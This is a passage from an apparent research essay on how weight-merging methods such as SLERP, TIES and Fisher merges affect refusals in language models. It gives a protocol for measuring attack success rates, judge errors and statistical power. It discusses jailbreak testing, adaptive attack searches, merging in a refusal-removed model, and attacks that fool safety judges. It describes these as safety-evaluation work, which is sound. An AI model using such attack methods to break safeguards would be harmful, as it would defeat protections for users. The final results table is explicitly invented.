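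The paper argues that a merge of a base and its chat version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Its own results don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges scored above the base, by up to 2.6 points, and most of the Qwen merges also scored above theirs. These differences are small and could be partly noise, but most are in the less safe direction. Averaging weights doesn't guarantee that a merge's behaviour stays between that of its two parents, and the best merges are in fact more accurate than both.

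The paper also argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base. This overlooks how usable the models are. The Gemma base scores only 19.4% on IFEval, so a merge that follows instructions almost as well as the chat model might be much more helpful to someone with a harmful request, even if it contains no more knowledge than the base.

Neither ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, nor WMDP, a test of knowledge, measures refusals. The Gemma merges with a chat share of 50% or less all score 43.2 or 43.3 on ToxiGen, which looks more like a model giving the same answer to nearly every item than a stable level of safety. The sharp drop at 90% is a good reason to test refusals at high chat shares, but it doesn't show how far the refusal rate would fall.

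### Large and small task vectors

Equal coefficients don't give models equal influence if their task vectors differ in length. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, measured an extreme case with two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The supervised model's task vector was about 30 times as long as the other's.

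If two task vectors are at right angles and have lengths of 30 and 1, their linear average points only 1.9° away from the longer one, and the shorter one contributes about 0.1% of the average's squared length. Measured by distance, the merge is almost indistinguishable from a scaled-down copy of the supervised model.

The length of a task vector is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems. In the rows with coefficients, Yuan and colleagues first kept the largest 30% of the entries in each task vector and rescaled the result to the vector's original length.

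| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
| Both, coefficients of 0.5 | 46.3 |
| Both, coefficients of 0.707 | 48.5 |
| Both, coefficients of 1 | 47.8 |
| Both, tuned coefficients | 49.3 |
| TIES | 37.8 |
| DARE | 14.5 |

Every merge with equal coefficients beat both original models, which would be surprising if the longer task vector had masked the effect of the shorter one. Adding two vectors preserves both in full, even when one is much longer than the other.

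A rule that compares the models' entries is more sensitive to the size of their changes. Where the two models moved a weight in opposite directions, TIES would nearly always keep the supervised model's change. Yuan and colleagues offer this as a reason for its poor score. But when they replaced only the trimming step of TIES with their own, the score rose from 37.8 to 48.4, so trimming was probably the main cause. They also describe the conflict between the two task vectors as severe because 45% of the weights moved in opposite directions, but for two unrelated vectors the figure would be about 50%.

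Raw SLERP gives perpendicular task vectors coefficients of 0.707, so a SLERP merge of these two might have beaten the linear average by about 2 points just because its coefficients are larger.

Versions of SLERP that first scale the vectors to equal length would behave very differently. If the task vectors had lengths of 30 and 1, and the result were rescaled to their average length, the long vector would get a coefficient of 0.37 and the short one a coefficient of 11. Nobody would deliberately choose a coefficient of 11, but a default setting could easily produce one.

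Yuan and colleagues tested reasoning and knowledge, but not refusals. The same imbalance could arise when a model safety-trained by reinforcement learning is merged with an expert trained by supervised fine-tuning, because the safety task vector would be the shorter one. The imbalance can also favor refusals, as in the Gemma merges of Choudhary and colleagues, where the refusal task vector was longer and overwhelmed harm grading.

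Lengthening a task vector does not reliably protect what it encodes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also reports merges that went past the chat model, with λ above 1. Between λ = 1.1 and λ = 2, IFEval scores fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and scores on hard mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%. A model this degraded could have a misleadingly low ASR.

Less extreme merges can also produce degenerate text. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, merged using TIES, DARE-TIES and task vector addition. It reports that the merged models' text can degenerate even when their overall scores seem to improve. Song and Zheng describe the same difficulty for merges that subtract an unwanted behaviour, since a large subtraction often harms fluency and a small one may leave the safety problem in place.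 Reading some of a merged model's answers is an easy way to catch this.

### A case in which the merging rule mattered

The clearest effect of the merging rule appears in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, in which Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 rules. They trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on pairs of better and worse answers. Each version's data covered helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination of these. They then merged the five versions of each model.

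The paper's harmlessness score is the average of two tests: SaladBench, which measures how often a model's answers to harmful prompts are safe, and OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, or refusing harmless prompts. Higher scores are better on both, so the OR-Bench score is presumably the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. In the table, DELLA-TIES is TIES with random dropping that is more likely to keep large entries, and RESM is the paper's own extension of TSV-M.

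| Merging rule | Llama, SaladBench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, SaladBench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Linear average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Adding task vectors | 91.4 | 28.3 | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| DELLA-TIES | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| TSV-M | 89.4 | 67.8 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

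RESM raised Llama's harmlessness score from 59.1 to 79.6. All of that gain came from OR-Bench, while the score for handling harmful prompts fell by about 1 point. Across all 13 merging rules, Llama's SaladBench scores ranged only from 88.0 to 92.2, but its OR-Bench scores ranged from 28.3 to 70.0. The choice of rule hardly changed how safely the merged model handled harmful prompts but greatly changed how many harmless ones it answered, and a test of ASR alone would have missed nearly all of this variation.

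TIES and TSV-M make the best comparison, because their SaladBench scores for Llama were almost equal but their OR-Bench scores differed by 39 points. Both methods merged the same five models, so the choice of models can't explain the gap.

The models' proportions and the size of their changes might still affect the results. Adding task vectors and linear averaging follow the same straight line when the shares are equal, yet their OR-Bench scores differed by 13 points, which suggests that the scaling coefficient alone has a large effect. Yang and colleagues gave most of the rules their own scaling factor, and RESM also changes each model's share layer by layer. The five Llama models also differed. The one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored 58.9 on OR-Bench by itself, while the other four scored between 22 and 42, so a rule that favoured that model would look better.

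None of the 13 rules is a curved average. TSV-M and RESM reduce the overlap between task vectors before adding them, and the others average, trim or rescale. The result is good evidence that the choice of merging rule can matter, but only indirect evidence that a different metric would matter.

The ranking of the rules also depended on the models. TIES was among the worst on OR-Bench with Llama but among the best with Mistral. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama in three successive stages and merged the models from all three. Adding their task vectors gave an OR-Bench score of 85.0, compared with 28.3 for the merge of five separately trained models, but the SaladBench score was lower, at 86.1 compared with 91.4. Two of the three models scored above 70 on OR-Bench before merging. If each task vector was measured from the original chat model, the sum also counted the first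 stage of training three times and the second stage twice.

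## How to run a comparison that isolates the geometry

No comparison described so far changes only the metric and measures the effect on refusals. Anyone who can merge models and test them on harmful requests could run one. The main extra work is building control merges, each of which copies one feature of a curved merge, such as its distance from the base, but not its geometry. If a control refuses as often as the curved merge, the copied feature is enough to explain the result.

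### Step 1: measure angles and lengths

For each pair of models, compute the cosine between their full weights and the cosine between their task vectors, and record the length of each task vector. If the merging software handles each layer or tensor separately, take these measurements for each one. In the Gemma models that Choudhary and colleagues merged, the refusal task vector's length ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 across layers, and a single figure for the whole model would not show that variation.

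Then build the linear and spherical merges and compute

relative gap = ‖spherical merge − linear merge‖ / ‖linear merge − base‖

If the gap between the spherical and linear merges is below about 1%, the comparison should leave out the spherical merge, because the two are nearly identical. The 1% is a rule of thumb, but with equal shares and perpendicular task vectors, mergekit's SLERP switches to linear averaging at a gap of about 0.8%. When the models share a base, the gap will often be below 1% for SLERP on full weights, but rarely for SLERP on task vectors. The gap should be computed after rounding the weights to the format in which the models will run, since rounding can erase small differences.

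### Step 2: fix the models and proportions, then build the merges

A fair comparison uses the same checkpoints and shares for every merge, and the experimenter chooses them before looking at any safety results. Tuning the shares for only one method would give it an unfair advantage. Three or more models make a better test than two, because with two equally long task vectors in equal shares, the spherical and linear merges differ only in length.

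The merges to build are:

- a linear merge, which for LoRA adapters means averaging the products of the thin matrices
- a spherical merge of the task vectors, and one of the full weights if it passed the check in step 1
- a Fisher merge, with every model's Fisher values scaled to the same total
- for adapters, a symmetry-aware merge such as GeoMerge

Test the original models as well, as a baseline.

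### Step 3: add controls

| Control | Compare it with | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear merge, rescaled | Each curved merge | The curved merge is just nearer to the base or further from it |
| Fisher merge with shuffled weights | Fisher merge from safety data | Any similar set of uneven shares would have worked |
| Fisher merge from task data | Fisher merge from safety data | Weighting by sensitivity helps whatever the data |
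| Average of the adapter products, cut to the same rank and rescaled | Symmetry-aware merge | The merged update just has a different rank or size |

The rescaled linear merge is

base + s × (linear merge − base), where s = ‖curved merge − base‖ / ‖linear merge − base‖

If the curved merge worked tensor by tensor, the rescaled merge needs a separate s for each tensor. In the two-weight example from the first section, s is 1.9 and the rescaled merge is identical to SLERP on the task vectors. With more models or unequal shares, a spherical average of whole task vectors can differ from the rescaled merge, but only in the proportions in which it combines them, so those proportions would explain any better result.

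A Fisher merge can be shuffled by putting the Fisher values in each tensor into a random order, using the same order for every model. For example, if a tensor has two weights, with Fisher values of 9 and 1 in model A and 1 and 3 in model B, A's shares of the two weights are 90% and 25%. Swapping the values in both models changes A's shares to 25% and 90%, so its average share stays the same, but the shares no longer match the sensitivities. Swapping them only in A would give 50% and 75%, which changes the average. The shuffled merge then needs rescaling to the original Fisher merge's distance from the base, and it helps to try several random orders in case one gives an unusual result by chance.

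The Fisher merges from task data and safety data should use the same number of prompts and the same formula, so that only the choice of data differs.

Checking the test itself is also worthwhile. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a procedure for detecting changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. Each model answers every question twice, and the two sets of answers should show no difference beyond chance. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on known proportions of harmful advice to find out how large a change must be for the test to detect it.

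Someone merging models could do the same by adding known amounts of a model with its refusal behavior removed. When Ma and colleagues did this with Llama, the attack success rate was 18.2% at a merge coefficient of 0.2 and 24.7% at 0.4. A test that can't distinguish those two merges is unlikely to detect a smaller effect of geometry.

### Step 4: measure more than the attack success rate

The comparison starts with static requests and a definition of a harmful answer written in advance. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) finds that papers use different criteria and that the differences affect the reported results. The requests need checking too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a request gets a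 higher attack success rate without being less safe.

Every merge should also get the same settings and the same number of attempts. A request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each attempt has about a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B the same 160 prompts without any jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study that took one answer per prompt reported 31%, though it used a different judge.

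Testing with only one answer per prompt can also mislead, and misclassifies 7.6% of prompts according to *The Instability of Safety* (2025). Setting the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) to zero reduces this problem, as does averaging results over several answers per prompt.

The adaptive test should run the attack from scratch against each merge, because an attack tuned on the linear merge and reused on the others would make the linear merge look worse than it is. The test should also include more than one kind of attack, since Ma and colleagues found that some models ranked differently under an automatic search than under a set of jailbreak templates. Their search took about 3.5 minutes per request, so 400 requests would take about 23 hours for each merge on one graphics card.

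If the models can reason before answering, the comparison should include runs with reasoning on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and asked whether it would seek more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, the model gave the safe answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points.

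The comparison should measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, how well it performs ordinary tasks, and whether it can still grade how harmful a request is. The Gemma merges of Choudhary and colleagues had largely lost that last ability.

The last step is to check the quality of the text, because gibberish contains no usable instructions and so lowers the ASR. If a model has an ASR of 20% and merging turns a random quarter of its answers into nonsense, the ASR falls to 15%, although the model is no better at refusing.

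*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* describes the degeneration in merged models as localized, so a general score averaged over many answers could easily hide it. A better approach is to sort the answers to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and broken text, and to report the share of each. Software can flag repeated phrases and answers that run to the length limit, but someone should also read a random sample without knowing which merge produced each answer.

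Broken text can also raise the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study in which the judge marked some answers as harmful even though they contained only special markers.

### Judge errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes affect the ASR:

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it marks as harmful. In one of the paper's examples, two systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

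Much smaller differences would matter in a comparison of merges. Suppose that two merges have a true ASR of 20% and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from both. If the FPR is 5% for one merge and 10% for the other, the measured ASRs are 22% and 26%. The FPRs could differ like this if one merge tends to add long explanations to its refusals and the judge misclassifies some of them as harmful.

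If someone labels a sample of answers from each merge by hand, without knowing which merge wrote them, the formula can be turned around:

true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also estimates a judge's error rates from human labels, and notes that most evaluations give no margin of error. Correcting for those error rates has its own uncertainty. With 80 safe answers labelled, an estimated false positive rate of 10% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A quicker first check is to read only the answers to prompts on which the judge rated two merges differently, because the measured gap comes entirely from those prompts.

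Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Ma and colleagues compared their rule, which required two judges to agree, with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The rule scored 0.66, while the judges scored 0.78 and 0.42 on their own, so the better judge alone matched the human labels more closely.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automatic judges against human labels on answers to jailbreaks and other harmful prompts. Their accuracy was often close to chance, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. This probably exaggerates the problem for static tests, because the human labels covered only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the many plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result is more worrying for adaptive tests, where attacks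 can succeed by fooling the judge.

### Step 5: ask enough prompts and repeat the training

Suppose that two merges have ASRs near 20% and each gets its own set of 400 prompts. The standard error of the difference between them, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.0283

Kaplan multiplies the standard error by 2.8 to get the smallest difference that a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time. Here that is 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 3.5 points, the largest between merging rules in Ma and colleagues' grid, would take

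2.8² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.035² ≈ 2,050 prompts per merge

Short lists of requests are much less sensitive to small changes. With 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, Kaplan could not detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points.

Using the same prompts for every merge reduces the number of prompts needed, because differences in how hard the prompts are to refuse then affect all the merges alike. If the judge rates two merges differently on a share d of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between their refusal rates is roughly √(d / number of prompts).

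| Share of prompts rated differently | Smallest difference detectable with 400 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (as if the merges were unrelated) | 7.9 points | 2,050 |
| 16% | 5.6 points | 1,020 |
| 10% | 4.4 points | 640 |
| 5% | 3.1 points | 320 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that gives 16% at this ASR. Those tests measured ability, not refusals. Merges of the same models are probably more alike than typical pairs, so the share could be lower. A pilot with 100 prompts would give a rough estimate.

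Averaging several answers to each prompt can help further. On a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. But repeated answers and reworded versions of a prompt don't count as new prompts. Sending 400 requests in five wordings each gives 2,000 answers but only 400 independent requests.

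Adaptive tests often use too few prompts to detect small differences. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, the automatic search broke a SubSafe-Merge model on 36% of 50 requests and a SafeMERGE-style model on 24%. Twelve requests broke only the SubSafe-Merge model and six broke only the other. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur 24% of the time if either model were equally likely to be the one that broke. With this much disagreement between the models, a test of 50 requests can reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more.

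Testing many merges raises the risk of false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that comparing every pair of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, which is 45 for ten merges. Choosing a few comparisons in advance and correcting for their number is better. With Holm's method, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one misses its threshold.

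*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for these calculations. The software requires the result for each prompt, not just the totals. In a reanalysis of nine models' scores on the 14,042 MMLU questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after the correction.

More prompts can't make up for having only one set of fine-tuned models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models trained five times on the same data, with only the random seed changed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes agreed within their margins of error, so the size of the problem varies.

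The comparison should use several fine-tuning seeds, with every merge built from each resulting set of models and the gap between merges calculated within each set. Any effect of the seed that is the same for all the merges then cancels out. If the geometry had no effect, six gaps would all have the same sign about 3% of the time, and five gaps about 6%. If the models were downloaded and can't be retrained, the result applies only to those models.

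### Reading the results

The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose the base is a raw text predictor and we merge three LoRA adapters, one each for safety, mathematics and coding. Every merge gets the same 1,000 harmful requests, and the judge rates any two merges differently on about 10% of them. The figures are ASRs unless the row is labeled otherwise.

| Possible result | What it would show | Invented numbers | Does it hold? |
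|---|---|---|---|
| The linear merge scores very differently when tested twice | The test is too noisy | 20.0% and 20.4% | No |
| The spherical merge is safer than the linear merge but not the rescaled one | Distance from the base explains the gain | 15.1%, against 20.0% and 15.6% | Yes |
| The spherical merge is safer than the rescaled linear merge | The sphere found better proportions | 15.1% and 15.6% | No |
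| The Fisher merge from safety data is safer than its shuffled copy | It matters which weights get the larger shares | 14.0% and 18.9% | Yes |
| Fisher merges from safety data and task data are equally safe | The choice of data hardly matters | 14.0% and 21.2% | No |
| The symmetry-aware merge is safer than the product average with the same rank and length | The symmetry-aware average itself helps | 19.3% and 19.7% | No |
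| The Fisher merge from safety data refuses more harmless requests than the linear merge | It may just be more cautious | 6.2% and 5.9% refused | No |
| The Fisher merge from safety data gives more broken answers than the linear merge | Damage may explain its low ASR | 1.1% and 1.0% broken | No |

The standard error of each difference in ASR is about 1 point, so the 0.5-point gap between the spherical and rescaled linear merges is not significant. Its 90% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points. Kaplan would report that any difference is probably smaller than 2.1 points, which still allows for a small benefit.

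The gap between the Fisher merge and its shuffled copy is 4.9 points, well beyond the noise. If five more sets of seeds gave gaps of 3.1, 5.6, 4.2, 2.8 and 5.0 points, the average over all six would be 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 5.4. That would be good evidence that weighting by sensitivity on harmful prompts protects refusals in these models, at least on plain requests. If an adaptive attack then broke both merges 45% of the time, the benefit might not extend to jailbreaks.
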